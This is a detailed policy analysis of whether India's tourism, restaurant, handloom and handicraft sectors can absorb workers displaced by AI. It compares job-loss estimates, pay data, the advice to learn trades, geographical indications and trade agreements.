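The World Travel & Tourism Council (WTTC), an industry body, estimates 46.2 million jobs for 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *India poised to become global tourism powerhouse, WTTC reports* (2026). That is little more than half the ministry's total, presumably because the two define tourism differently.

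Restaurants employ more than 8.5 million people, according to an industry figure in Restaurant India's *LPG Shortage Hits Restaurants Hard, Jobs and Business at Risk*. Many of these workers serve both tourists and local people, so adding this figure to the tourism total would count some of them twice.

Visitor numbers need similar care:

| Count for 2025 | Millions | What it includes |
|---|---:|---|
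| Foreign tourist arrivals | 9.15 | Foreign nationals, many of them of Indian origin |
| Non-resident Indian arrivals | 11.07 | Indian citizens who live abroad |
| International tourist arrivals | 20.22 | Both groups above |
| Domestic tourist visits | 4,287 | Visits within India, not separate people |

NITI Aayog prefers the figure for foreign arrivals to the one for international arrivals because it better reflects demand from outside the diaspora. But a third of foreign arrivals in 2025 were also classed as "Indian diaspora", and only 39%, or about 3.6 million, came for leisure. People visiting relatives may stay with them and not need a guide.

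The domestic total is about three visits per person in the country, and a pilgrim who crosses several states can be counted more than once. The total rose by 46% in one year. Some of that increase probably came from the Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival that drew enormous crowds in early 2025, so the rise is weak evidence of steady work for hotel staff. Crisil (2025), a ratings and research company, noted that tourism engaged more than 13% of the workforce in 2024 but produced only about 5% of GDP. It called for higher incomes and stable, year-round livelihoods.

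### When the visitors stop coming

Hotel cleaners lose work when rooms are empty, even if a machine can't do their job. The pandemic is the clearest example. In a study for the tourism ministry, NCAER estimated that India had 34.8 million direct tourism jobs before Covid-19 and lost 14.5 million of them, or 42%, in April to June 2020. The shortfall narrowed to 5.2 million in the next quarter and 1.8 million in the one after. The estimates end before the second wave of infections in 2021.

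Foreign visitors took much longer to return. Arrivals fell from 10.9 million in 2019 to 2.7 million in 2020 and 1.5 million in 2021, then rose to 6.44 million in 2022, according to IBEF's *Tourism and Hospitality Infographic February 2026* (2026). In 2025, arrivals were still 16% below the 2019 level. A guide who worked only with foreigners could have lost 86% of their usual customers by 2021, while a hotel popular with Indian families was filling up again.

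Visa policy can have a similar effect on a particular group of workers. India restricted visas for Bangladeshis after Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024, and arrivals from Bangladesh dropped from 1.75 million in 2024 to 0.47 million in 2025. Total arrivals fell by 8.1%, even though arrivals from all other countries rose by 5.8%. Hotels near the Kolkata hospitals that treat Bangladeshi patients could not easily replace those guests with tourists visiting other parts of India.

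War reduced travel to India in 2026. The country had 972,000 foreign arrivals in February, up 2% from a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Tourism's *Monthly Tourism Snapshot Feb 2026* (2026). US and Israeli strikes on Iran then disrupted shipping and travel across the Gulf. In April, India had 534,000 foreign arrivals, down 14% from April 2025, according to the ministry's *Monthly Tourism Snapshot April 2026* (2026). Comparing the same month in each year removes most of the seasonal pattern, but the conflict may not explain the whole fall.

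The same conflict interrupted India's imports of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which about 85% of the country's restaurants use as their main cooking fuel, according to Argus Media. Deccan Herald's *LPG shortage* (2026) reported that a fifth of Mumbai's hotels and restaurants shut in March. Restaurant India estimated that around 10% of outlets had closed temporarily and warned that 500,000 to 700,000 people could lose their jobs if the shortage continued. That would be 6% to 8% of the workforce. The restaurant industry was asking the government for gas at the time, so it had reason to stress the danger.

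Large companies had less trouble. Jubilant FoodWorks, which runs Domino's in India, reported only a slight effect on sales growth at existing restaurants, and its profit for January to March rose 67%, according to BW Retail World's *Jubilant FoodWorks Q4 Profit Jumps 67% To Rs 82 Cr*. Most of that quarter came before the shortage, but big chains can find other fuels and survive a bad month more easily than a family restaurant can. They can also afford kitchen machines, so a cook who moves to a chain for security may be moving closer to automation.

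Household incomes matter more than foreign visitors in a normal year, because Indians account for 86% of travel and tourism spending in the country, according to WTTC. Families can postpone a holiday or eat at home when money is short. During the gas shortage, people dined out 8% to 10% less often and spent less on each visit. AI could cause a similar fall if it reduced the pay of software and call-centre workers, many of whom can afford restaurants and hotels, and waiters would then lose work even though no machine could do their job.

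### Which occupations meet the definition

The judgements below leave out epidemics, wars and visa rules, which would reduce employment with or without AI.

| Occupation | Judgement at five years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant chefs | Pass | They taste, adapt and supervise, and AI mainly helps with planning |
| Canteen cooks | Pass | AI adds little, though ordinary machines are a serious threat |
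| Cooks in fast-food chains and delivery-only kitchens | Unknown | Machines may lower the skill and pay of the work |
| Waiters | Pass, with less confidence | Robots carry plates but do few of their other tasks |
| Telephone order-takers | Probably fail | Customers can order through software |
| Delivery riders | Pass, with less confidence | Traffic and stairs still defeat affordable machines |
| Travel clerks | Probably fail | AI can plan and book ordinary trips |
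| Hotel receptionists | Probably fail in large hotels; unknown in guesthouses | Guests can check themselves in, but small hotels combine many tasks in one job |
| Guides who lead groups | Pass, with less confidence | Visitors may pay for company and practical help |
| Guides paid mainly for a foreign language | Probably fail | Translation is cheap and improving |
| Tourist drivers | Pass | Self-driving cars are unlikely to spread widely on Indian roads by 2031 |
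| Hotel cleaners | Pass | Suitable robots would cost far more than wages |

Goyal's claim is therefore strongest for the people who cook and clean, and weakest for the office work that brings them customers.

The ten-year outlook is hardest to judge for drivers and fast-food cooks. Robots can already do much of a driver's work in some places, and a cheap Indian version of Flippy would change the prospects for fry cooks within a few years of going on sale. Restaurant chefs look safer, but many learned by doing the repetitive work that kitchen machines are designed to take over.

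## Comparing the jobs at risk with the work these sectors can offer

AI is unlikely to take much work from restaurant chefs, hotel cleaners or weavers of plain cloth before 2031, which helps the people who already do these jobs. Goyal's four fields would also have to hire many more workers, and pay them enough to live on, to help software testers and call-centre agents who lose their jobs.

### How many jobs AI could replace

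In July 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could do 9% to 17% of non-farm tasks in India, according to Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs* (2026). It put 8% to 12% of non-farm jobs at risk of replacement and expected AI to make workers more productive in another 42% to 48%. The estimate covers the next decade, according to HR Katha's *Up to 12% of India's non-farm jobs face AI substitution risk* (2026).

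About 300 million people worked outside farming in 2025, according to *India’s Jobs in Transition*, the Ashoka University study. The bank's percentages therefore amount to:

300 million × 8% = 24 million jobs

300 million × 12% = 36 million jobs

The share of tasks depends on how difficult a task AI can handle. If AI can examine financial records or check whether an organisation follows regulations, the share is 13% to 15%, according to News Arena's *Gen-AI may replace 8-12 pc of India's non-agricultural jobs* (2026). Current models can already do much of that work, so the bottom of the range looks too low for a ten-year estimate.

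However, the bank expects AI to add only about 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 4% in total after ten years. That is small compared with the share of tasks AI could do, so the economists presumably expect many employers to adopt AI slowly or only in part. The 24 to 36 million are best understood as jobs that AI could replace, not as a forecast of dismissals. Some of the people in these jobs will retire within the decade anyway, and the loss will then fall on young people who would otherwise have been hired to replace them.

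The World Bank's figure is much lower. Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director of the World Bank Group, told ANI in October that "slightly above 4 per cent" of Indian jobs were at risk (Times of Oman, *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption*, 2026). He was speaking at the Indian launch of the bank's annual report and gave no calculation for the figure.

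Much of the gap between the two banks' estimates comes from farming. The World Bank's 4% is a share of all jobs. The Ashoka figures imply that about 490 million Indians of working age have jobs, so 4% is about 20 million. If hardly any of those 20 million jobs are on farms, they make up between 6% and 7% of non-farm employment, not far below Goldman Sachs' 8%.

The banks differ more over how many jobs AI could help with. AI could complement workers in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank figures in Business Today. If India matched that average and none of these jobs were on farms, they would make up about 26% of non-farm employment. Goldman Sachs expects that share to be at least 42%. Its forecast that AI will help far more Indians than it replaces therefore depends partly on how much help a worker must get to be counted as helped.

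Employers in India expect disruption to 28% of roles over five years, compared with 23% worldwide, according to a survey published on 3 December 2026 and reported in The New Indian Express' *Data entry clerks, administrative assistants to see max job losses* (2026). Disruption appears to include new jobs as well as lost ones, as it did in earlier editions of the survey. Worldwide, the employers expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million lost ones by 2032. They attribute only about 18 million of the losses to AI, along with 19 million of the gains.

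The survey in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) covers more than 1,500 major employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies. Such companies employ few of India's weavers or roadside cooks, so the 28% figure cannot be applied to the whole workforce. The survey is more useful for showing which jobs large firms plan to cut. In India, data entry clerks and administrative assistants are among the jobs with the worst prospects. News agencies disagree about human resources staff. PTI lists them among the occupations that will decline most, while IANS's *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026) lists them among those that will grow.

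NITI Aayog considered only technology and customer service in its October 2025 roadmap. If India carries on as before, NITI Aayog expects technology jobs to fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million in 2031, and customer service jobs from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million.

| What the estimate counts | Share of those jobs | Number of jobs | Period |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Non-farm jobs AI could replace | 8–12% | 24–36 million | Next ten years |
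| All jobs, including farming, that generative AI could automate | Just over 4% | About 20 million | No date given |
| Technology and customer service jobs lost in the worse scenario | 18–26% | 1.7–2.7 million | 2023–2031 |

The last row is a net figure that allows for new technology jobs replacing some of the old ones, while the first two rows do not subtract any new work. The last row also includes losses from weak economies abroad and political instability, not only from AI.

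### Software firms and call centres

In the better scenario, NITI Aayog expects 10 million technology jobs in 2031 instead of 6 million. Such a wide range comes from quite small differences in annual growth. The roadmap assumes that the revenue of the information technology (IT) services industry will grow by 3% to 9% a year, while the price that clients pay for each full-time worker will grow by 5% to 8%. If revenue grows more slowly than the price per worker, firms need fewer people:

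annual change in staff = (1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + growth in price per worker) − 1

If revenue grows by 3% a year and price by 8%, staff numbers fall by 4.6% a year, and a workforce of 7.75 million shrinks to 5.8 million over six years. If revenue grows by 9% and price by 5%, staff numbers rise by 3.8% a year and the workforce reaches 9.7 million. These results are close to the published figures of 6 million and 10 million, though the roadmap's figures also include an allowance for technology staff in other industries.

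AI lets one programmer do more, which raises the price a firm can charge per worker, and it may bring in new kinds of project, which would raise revenue. Officials can influence training and research but have little control over whether an American bank buys more Indian software. The better scenario therefore depends on foreign customers at least as much as on India acting "strategically".

The roadmap's evidence on productivity is also old. It comes from more than 35 pilot accounts, where generative AI improved software productivity by 10% to 20% overall and by up to 60% for simple applications. Coding tools have improved greatly since 2025, so gains of up to 60% may now apply to much more of the work. For customer service, the roadmap says AI could replace a first-level support agent "seamlessly". But it also describes AI that softens accents and translates speech in real time, which could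 bring India calls that companies used to handle in their home countries.

Employment in Indian technology has grown so far. Goldman Sachs found that the wider technology industry added nearly 700,000 jobs over three years, although the six largest listed IT services companies have cut about 64,000, according to IANS's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool*. Many of the new jobs are in global capability centres, the offices that multinational companies run in India to do their own technical and administrative work. An experienced engineer who leaves an IT services company may find a job at one of these centres. It is unclear from these totals whether the centres hire as many beginners as the IT services companies used to.

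The Ashoka study offers only indirect evidence about call centres. Client information workers were among the fastest-growing groups of mid-skill employees between 2018 and 2025, but the group also includes hotel receptionists and travel clerks. *India's Jobs in Transition* found 740,000 more keyboard operators, such as typists and data entry clerks, over the same period. But employers in the December survey expect some of India's largest job losses to be in data entry, so past growth is a poor guide to which jobs are safe.

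Job advertisements can show a change in hiring before it affects total employment. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly listings by about 20% for the most exposed white-collar occupations where it can readily replace workers, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The decline in hiring was steeper at the local offices of multinational companies than at purely local firms. The data cover several countries, and employers can hire without advertising, but the listings suggest that AI had begun to affect recruitment while total employment was still rising. The World Bank also warned that countries that depend on outsourcing will come under pressure as AI automates call-centre and back-office work, according to IANS's *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (2026).

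These industries contribute more to the economy than their share of jobs suggests. The World Bank cites Kenya, where finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth. India would similarly lose more income if it lost a million technology jobs than if it lost a million average ones.

### Room in the four fields

Replacing 24 to 36 million jobs over ten years would take 2.4 to 3.6 million new jobs a year, or 27% to 41% of India's recent non-farm job growth. According to *India's Jobs in Transition*, the country added about 62 million non-farm jobs between 2018–19 and 2025, or nearly 9 million a year. People entering the workforce filled many of those jobs, and young Indians will need more in the coming decade, so India would have to create additional work for displaced clerks and programmers.

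Goyal's fields are a small part of the economy. Handloom had about 3.5 million workers at the last census, and the tourism ministry counts 36.9 million direct jobs in tourism. There is no reliable total for handicrafts, and many restaurant workers are already counted in the tourism figure. Combined employment in handloom and tourism would have to grow by roughly 60% to 90% to provide 24 to 36 million new jobs.

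The tourism ministry's figures make this look possible, but its job totals probably rise whenever employment in general does, whether or not hotels are hiring. The figures show direct employment rising by 11% in the latest year, or about 3.7 million jobs. Ten more years of gains that size would supply 37 million.

Counts of people by occupation give a less hopeful picture. These are the wage jobs that the Ashoka researchers found India had added between 2018 and 2025:

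| Occupation group | Wage jobs added (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Cooks, serving staff and housekeeping supervisors | Under 2.0 |
| Cleaners, kitchen helpers and fast-food preparers | 4.7 |
| Business, finance and sales professionals | 2.7 |
| Software, database and network professionals | 2.4 |
| Office and clerical support workers | 1.7–1.8 |
| Keyboard operators | 0.7 |

At that pace, the first group would add fewer than 3 million jobs in ten years, at most an eighth of Goldman Sachs' lower estimate. The second group grew faster, but it includes people who clean homes, offices and cars. Neither group includes the self-employed, such as a cook who opened a food stall.

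The last four groups are all vulnerable to AI, and together they added about 7.6 million wage jobs. If employers stopped expanding these groups, even without dismissing anyone, India would need a similar number of extra jobs elsewhere over the next seven years to keep adding jobs at its recent pace. The cooks' group alone could not supply that many.

Goldman Sachs expects manual work to grow. It projects gains equal to about 4% of non-farm employment in physical occupations, 3% in craft and related trades and 2% among machine operators, according to News Arena. With 300 million non-farm workers, the craft gain would be about 9 million jobs. But the official classification groups handicraft workers with welders, builders and electricians, so the study has no separate forecast for handicrafts and doesn't clearly support Goyal. Machine operators include power-loom workers, and growth in their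 jobs could come partly at the expense of handloom weavers.

The projected gains also add up to 9%, the same as the projected losses among clerks (3%), professionals (3%), service and sales workers (2%) and technicians (1%). This match suggests that the economists may have moved displaced workers into manual occupations without testing separately whether employers there would want them. Their conclusion that AI will "reallocate labour across occupations" is plausible for the very long run, but a 45-year-old accounts clerk may well not become a welder within ten years.

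Displaced workers may not live near the new jobs either. Software and call-centre jobs are concentrated in large cities, while nearly nine in ten handlooms are in rural areas. Hotels are more widespread, but many hire seasonally, and someone renting a flat in Bengaluru would hesitate to leave it for four months' work in the hills.

### What the work pays

For many of the people at risk, pay is a bigger obstacle than the number of jobs. In 2025 the median professional earned 929 rupees a day at 2017 prices, while the median service or sales worker earned 328. Cooks, waiters and guides are all in the service and sales group. These figures from *India's Jobs in Transition* cover employees and casual workers outside farming.

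Someone who moved from the median professional's pay to the median service worker's would lose 65% of their daily pay, but actual losses would vary widely. A new graduate earns less than the median professional, so would lose less. A skilled chef in a good hotel earns more than the median for service workers, who also include shop assistants and security guards. Clerks, who face the greatest risk of replacement, are paid less than professionals but have more schooling than most service workers.

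The pay gap is also growing. After inflation, median pay rose by 22.6% for professionals between 2018–19 and 2025, but by only 8.2%, or about 1% a year, for service and sales workers, even though employers were hiring many more of them. Pay in elementary occupations, which include kitchen helpers and hotel cleaners, rose more slowly than in any other low-skill group, while the number of jobs grew by about 23 million. One likely reason is that many people took whatever work they could find.

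Office work also includes technicians and associate professionals, who do more routine technical and administrative work than professionals. Their median real pay fell by about 20%. The Ashoka researchers suggest that AI and other technologies may have reduced demand for these workers. That is possible, but generative AI was not widely available for the first half of the period. The group also added about 3 million workers, and if many were beginners, the median could have fallen without anyone taking a pay cut.

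Many people in Goyal's fields work for themselves. India added about 24 million self-employed workers outside farming in the seven years to 2025, alongside 38 million wage workers. Among the non-farm self-employed, 76% work on their own account without hired help, and they earn an average of 427 rupees a day at 2017 prices. Only 7.3% employ other people, and they average 961 rupees, slightly more than the median professional. A potter or guide can therefore do well by building a business that employs others, but few self-employed people do this. The survey cannot separate a self-employed person's profit from payment for their work, so these figures are less reliable than those for wages.

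Some of the apparent growth in self-employed service work probably never happened. The number of self-employed service and sales workers rose by about 18 million, while the number of self-employed managers fell by about the same amount. The Ashoka researchers think the survey may have stopped classifying people who run one-person shops as managers after 2021. The rise in service and sales workers therefore doesn't by itself show that tourism and retail created millions of new businesses.

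Displaced office workers would usually look first for mid-level jobs, such as technician or supervisor, but growth has been weakest there. When the researchers ranked occupations by schooling or pay, the share of Indians working in them rose at the bottom and, more modestly, at the top, but did not grow in the middle. Compared with people who left school before Class 8, the extra pay earned by those who finished Class 12 fell by 9 percentage points, and that earned by people with college degrees or diplomas fell by 4 points.

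### The advice to learn a trade

In June 2026, Goyal told an audience in Mumbai that the "AI ghost" would cool down. That same month, however, the government's chief economic adviser, V Anantha Nageswaran, said on an ANI podcast that globalisation had given an advantage to people with software and management degrees, but that this era was over. He recommended trades such as welding, plumbing, carpentry and electrical work to young people, and said caregiving, counselling and hospitality could become more important (NDTV, 2026).

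Nageswaran argued that work requiring human judgement and presence will keep its value as technology improves. He also argued that Indians give such work too little respect compared with people in Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea and China, so too many follow a fixed path from one degree to the next, or to the civil service examinations. He gave the example of a young chef who felt left behind by friends in other professions. He told the chef not to measure progress by social media posts, because technology could not easily copy what a chef had learned.

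That may be good advice about social media, but the chef may also have been right about the money. Median pay for professionals is nearly three times that of service workers. A skill that is hard to automate can still pay badly if many people have it or customers cannot afford to pay more.

The Ashoka figures partly support Nageswaran, since the pay advantage from education has shrunk. But professionals' pay grew faster than anyone else's, and the number of software, database and network professionals rose by 2.4 million, so the figures do not show that the era of office work was over by 2025. His forecast could still prove right, because AI has improved a great deal since then and a student who begins a degree in 2027 will not graduate for several years. But a family deciding between a degree and a welding course should not take it as a description of current pay.

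Ajit Ranade, an economist in Pune, replied in The Free Press Journal that Nageswaran was right to warn students and to take trades seriously, but that encouragement would not be enough. In India, a degree also brings prestige, better marriage prospects, a chance to migrate and some protection against insecure manual work. Official praise for trades such as plumbing will not change the minds of parents who have spent two decades steering a child towards engineering.

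Ranade's main objection is to the comparison with Europe, where guilds, apprenticeships, licences and wage bargaining have protected skilled workers for more than a century. A master electrician there can prove their skills, move up in the trade and negotiate pay. India has excellent craftspeople but no comparable bodies for its plumbers or repair technicians, and employers often distrust the certificates its training schemes award. A trade can therefore mean casual work with no written contract, insurance or pension. Ranade points to recent protests near Delhi, where factory workers demanded basic pay of around 20,000 rupees a month.

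This is a strong objection to presenting a trade as a safe career, but it does not show that a degree is a better choice for a particular student. Some graduates spend years preparing for government examinations that few of them pass, while an electrician would have been earning. Going by this objection, Nageswaran's advice would be sounder if workers had certificates that employers trust and contracts they could enforce.

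Ranade also disagrees about degrees. He argues that India still needs engineers, but ones who understand flooding, water shortages and electricity grids as well as the old formulas. He would place management and economics graduates in district governments to plan investments, improve purchasing and check results. These jobs would use the education that displaced office workers already have. But AI can do much of the analysis, so each district might need only a few people, and the government would have to pay them.

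### Too many cooks and too few customers

If the advice works, it could reduce the value of the trades it recommends. Restaurants employ about 8.5 million people, so 850,000 newcomers would increase the supply of workers by 10%. Those newcomers would be less than 4% of the people in even Goldman Sachs' lower estimate.

How far pay would fall depends on how many more people restaurants hire when wages drop. The elasticity of labour demand, e, measures this in the same way as the price elasticity of demand, with pay in place of price. For all the newcomers to find jobs with no other change in demand, pay would have to adjust as follows:

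pay after ÷ pay before = 1.10^(−1/e)

| Elasticity (e) | Change in pay |
|---|---:|
| 0.5 | −17% |
| 1.0 | −9% |
| 2.0 | −5% |

If the number of diners grew, wages would fall less or not at all. A minimum wage could also limit the fall, but some newcomers would then probably find no job, and self-employed guides and artisans have no minimum wage. Newcomers with more schooling might get the better jobs, such as restaurant manager, leaving less educated staff with fewer chances of promotion.

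Learning to weave a complicated handloom sari takes a long time. This protects experienced weavers from competition, but it also means that someone who has just lost a job cannot quickly switch to the trade.

Displaced office workers would also spend less in these sectors. Suppose a professional on median pay moves to a service job on median pay and works 300 days a year. The professional loses 601 rupees a day, or about 180,000 rupees a year at 2017 prices. If 5% of that money used to go to restaurants, holidays and crafts, those businesses lose 9,000 rupees a year. A median service worker earns about 98,000 rupees over 300 days, so the lost spending of roughly eleven such professionals would equal one service worker's pay.

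On these assumptions, the loss of customers matters less than the competition for jobs. Cheaper software may also raise profits and lower prices, and whoever benefits will spend some of the gain. But the losses would be concentrated in places such as the restaurants near a Bengaluru technology park, which could lose much of their lunchtime trade. Software engineers can also spend far more than 5% of their income on eating out and travel. If the profits go to shareholders and AI companies abroad, little of that money will be spent in Indian hotels.

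### Care, construction and repair

Several kinds of work that Goyal did not name have also been adding jobs. The figures again come from *India’s Jobs in Transition* and cover wage jobs between 2018 and 2025:

| Work | Jobs added (millions) | Main difficulty |
|---|---:|---|
| Construction and mining labour | 14.8 | Low pay and few chances of promotion |
| Police, firefighters, guards and watchmen | 2.9 | Cameras could replace some guards |
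| Supervisors and technicians in industry and construction | 1.8 | Usually needs technical training or experience |
| Nursing and midwifery associates | 1.7–1.8 | Hiring depends on health budgets |
| Electrical, electronic and telecom installers and repairers | 1.1 | Many would have to find their own customers |

Only construction has enough jobs to make a large difference. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could do only about 8% of its tasks, and employers in the December survey expect 10 million more jobs in construction trades worldwide by 2032. But low-skill workers hold about 97% of wage jobs in Indian construction, so labourers have few better jobs to move into. A displaced clerk in their forties may also be unable to carry bricks all day in the heat. Construction could employ many young people who have little schooling, but it pays poorly unless more of them can become skilled electricians,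 plumbers or site supervisors.

Care work is more promising for someone with a good education. A nurse has to be with the patient, and demand should grow as India's population ages. Goldman Sachs expects AI to help healthcare workers with tasks such as diagnosis rather than replace them. However, nursing associates belong to the broad group whose median pay fell by 20%. The study gives no separate figure for them, so it is unclear whether their pay fell too. People who look after the elderly at home often have less training than nurses and probably earn less. Most families cannot pay them a professional's wage, so many well-paid care jobs would need public money or insurance.

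Repair work suits people who already have technical knowledge. A network technician could learn to install solar panels or maintain medical equipment more easily than to weave. AI could help find faults for a person to fix. There are still few repair jobs. Real pay in the broad craft and trades group that includes repairers rose 8% to 12% over the seven years, more slowly than for professionals but at least as fast as for service workers.

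The groups in the table, excluding construction and mining labour, added about 7.6 million wage jobs in seven years, or 1.1 million a year. Goldman Sachs' estimate implies a need for at least 2.4 million a year, and existing applicants would fill many of the posts anyway. The Ashoka researchers therefore recommend expanding a wider range of industries that employ many people, including manufacturing, logistics, education and health as well as hospitality. They also argue for making low-paid jobs more productive through formal contracts, training and credit for very small businesses. These measures could matter more to a hotel cleaner or a self-employed potter than the ministry's "AI-proof" label.

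## Choosing support and revising the list

When asked in Berlin about incentives for the "AI-proof" sectors, Goyal mentioned "people led", "opportunity led", government and private initiatives, Webindia123 reported. A weavers' cooperative that opens its own shop is presumably people-led, but the meaning of "opportunity led" is less clear. His answer included no spending commitments.

With a list of sectors, the commerce ministry could still use its existing powers over trade and product names. Most of these powers help sell goods, but the working definition of "AI-proof" includes earnings, so the ministry also needs to know how much of the extra revenue reaches workers.

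### Whether a protected name pays the weaver

The government has made it cheap to protect a product's name with a geographical indication (GI). In 2025 it cut application fees by 80%, and it reimburses up to 200,000 rupees of the cost of registering each GI, according to the Press Information Bureau's *GI Tags* (2026). It also offers up to 150,000 rupees for enforcing a GI and other legal expenses. Finding imitations and proving they aren't genuine probably costs much more.

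A protected name can raise prices. Textile Value Chain cites research that found the region of origin mattered more to the price of Australian wine in 2000 than in 1992. But many winemakers sell under their own label, while a weaver who works for a merchant is paid by the piece and may never learn what the customer paid.

The Press Information Bureau says rural artisans' incomes rose 20–30%, attributing the figure to the Ministry of Textiles but citing no study. Its success story is jaggery, an unrefined sugar, from Muzaffarnagar. A company owned by 545 farmers exported 30 tonnes to Bangladesh in 2025, or about 55 kilograms per farmer. If the geographical indication (GI) added 10 rupees to the price per kilogram, the average farmer gained about 550 rupees that year. Officials often make this mistake of reporting sales when the policy is meant to raise incomes.

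The most detailed Indian evidence concerns the Banarasi sari, which received a GI in 2009. Basole studied the industry in *Authenticity, Innovation, and the Geographical Indication in an Artisanal Industry* (2015) and summarised the findings in Policy Wonks' *Geographical Indication* (2015). Traders, officials and well-off master weavers led the consultations, held in hotels outside the weavers' neighbourhoods. The application was in English, with no copies in the local language. Five years later, many weavers did not know the GI existed. They earned barely 150 rupees a day, less than manual labourers.

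Basole's summary doesn't give the price of a sari before and after the GI, and reliable figures of that kind are hard to find for any Indian craft, so the example below uses invented prices. It assumes a sari takes 20 days to weave, at the 150 rupees a day Basole reports.

| | Before the GI | After, if the piece rate stays the same | After, if the weaver's share stays the same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
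| Merchant's price (rupees) | 10,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Weaver's pay (rupees) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| Weaver's share | 30% | 24% | 30% |

The price rises by 25% in both cases. The weaver's pay also rises by 25%, in line with the official claim, only if the merchant passes on 750 of the extra 2,500 rupees. Basole thinks whether the merchant does so depends on the weavers' bargaining power, which is weak because they have no union and work at the end of long chains of subcontractors.

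Pochampally ikat, a tie-and-dye cloth from southern India, received its GI in 2005. Some years later, the cluster lost half of its more than 10,000 weavers in two years as wages fell and raw materials became more expensive, according to Samal's *Pochampally Ikat hit by triple whammy*. This shows that a GI cannot make up for expensive yarn, but it does not prove that the GI was useless, because weavers had been leaving before the GI too and more might have left without it.

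A GI can also harm some producers. The Banarasi GI covers only cloth made by certain methods, which excludes power-loom weavers in the same city. Basole would let everyone in Banaras use the city's name and certify handwoven cloth separately, for example with the existing Handloom Mark. Imitations from Surat or China still couldn't use the name, but handloom weavers would depend on buyers looking for the second label.

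India has over 800 GIs and wants 10,000 by 2030. It has granted about 50 a year since 2014 and would now need to grant about 2,000 a year to meet that target. Officials working at that speed are unlikely to consult weavers any better than they did in Banaras. A slower programme could produce the missing evidence. The ministry could record prices and piece rates in a cluster before its GI takes effect and again two years later, and compare them with those in a similar cluster without a GI over the same period.

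### Malls, fairs and online shops

Under the One District One Product scheme, each district promotes a speciality, such as a craft or a food. The central government allocated 50 billion rupees in 2023–24 for "Unity Malls" in every state to sell these products, along with GI goods and other handicrafts. That money would have given each of the 3.52 million workers in the last handloom census about 14,200 rupees, nearly three months' income for a household on 5,000 rupees a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because the malls serve other producers too and should last for decades. But a busy mall doesn't necessarily raise artisans' incomes, so the government should publish what the malls' suppliers earn.

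Trade fairs cost less, and India has shown GI products at fairs in Birmingham and Berlin. But fairs only help sellers meet buyers, and the sellers are more likely to be merchants than weavers.

Good evidence from Egypt shows that export orders can raise weavers' incomes. For *Exporting and Firm Performance* (2017), Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman helped find foreign buyers for handmade rugs and offered the orders to randomly selected small producers. Those offered orders made 16–26% more profit than those who were not. Most of these businesses were little more than an owner and a loom, so profit was close to income. Exporting also led the producers to make better rugs and spend more time on each one.

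The Egyptian producers received orders through an intermediary who knew what foreign customers wanted. An Indian scheme that only pays for a stand at a fair may achieve much less. The total effect also depends on the size of the market, and India's handloom exports are small relative to the number of weavers.

Online shops could let weavers keep more of the price by selling without a merchant. Private companies are most likely to help in this area, and Goyal's July meeting with Google covered market access and digital training, according to Prokerala. PIB describes the government's craft marketplace as a way to reduce the number of intermediaries and support fair pay. Comparing sellers' incomes before and after they join would show whether it meets those aims. Weavers who sell online also have to photograph the cloth, pack it and accept returns, which takes time away from the loom.

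### Tariffs and visas

As of early December 2026, India and the European Union have finished negotiating their free trade agreement but have not signed it, and exporters cannot use the new tariffs yet. The two sides plan to sign it on 16 December, during Prime Minister Modi's visit to Brussels, according to Times of Oman. The European Parliament must then approve it. The EU's ambassador expects it to take effect in the first half of 2027 (Milwaukee Sun's *India-EU FTA* (2026)), while Goyal has mentioned March or April and the chair of a European Parliament committee expects the middle of the year (EconoTimes' *India-EU Pact Awaits Approvals as Officials Offer Different 2027 Timetables* (2026)).

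EU tariffs on Indian goods will fall to zero immediately for more than 80% of product categories and eventually for 99% of exports by value. Goyal argues that this will give a decisive boost to handicrafts and other industries that employ many people, according to IANS (2026). In return, India will lower its tariffs on European goods such as wine.

Suppose a German importer buys a handwoven shawl for 100 euros and pays a 10% tariff. The agreement saves the importer 10 euros. If the weaver gets 30 of the 100 euros, a 10% raise would cost 3 euros. The saving would cover that, but the agreement doesn't require the importer to pass any of it on. The agreement also covers power-loom cloth, handloom's main competitor. If both faced the same tariff before, the agreement won't make handloom cheaper relative to power-loom cloth.

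A separate agreement on GIs was still being negotiated in August. A Banarasi sari may therefore enter Europe tariff-free before European law protects its name.

India's trade agreement with the United Kingdom took effect on 15 July 2026 (Tripathi and Swarup, *CETA*, 2026). It removes British tariffs on nearly 99% of India's exports (IANS, *India-UK FTA comes into effect, bilateral trade poised to leap*, 2026) and lets some Indian workers enter Britain temporarily. When the two countries signed it in 2025, Indian officials said that up to 1,800 chefs, yoga teachers and classical musicians a year could go to Britain to fulfil contracts. Even if chefs took every place, there would be one place for every 4,700 people who work in India's restaurants.

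A related agreement exempts Indians on temporary assignments, and their employers, from British social security contributions for five years, up from three, according to IANS's *India-UK trade pact operational from July 15* (2026). This mainly helps Indian companies that send staff abroad, such as software firms. A chef who gets a place in London would almost certainly earn far more than at home, so entry rights may help each recipient more than any other measure here, but there are too few places to affect employment among cooks in India.

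### Supporting sectors or supporting workers

Some problems are specific to one sector, and only targeted help can solve them. Training courses and income support will not stop a trader in Assam from selling power-loom gamosas as handloom, and a small potter cannot negotiate with the European Union. The Egyptian experiment is the best evidence for this kind of support because it compared similar producers and measured profits as well as sales.

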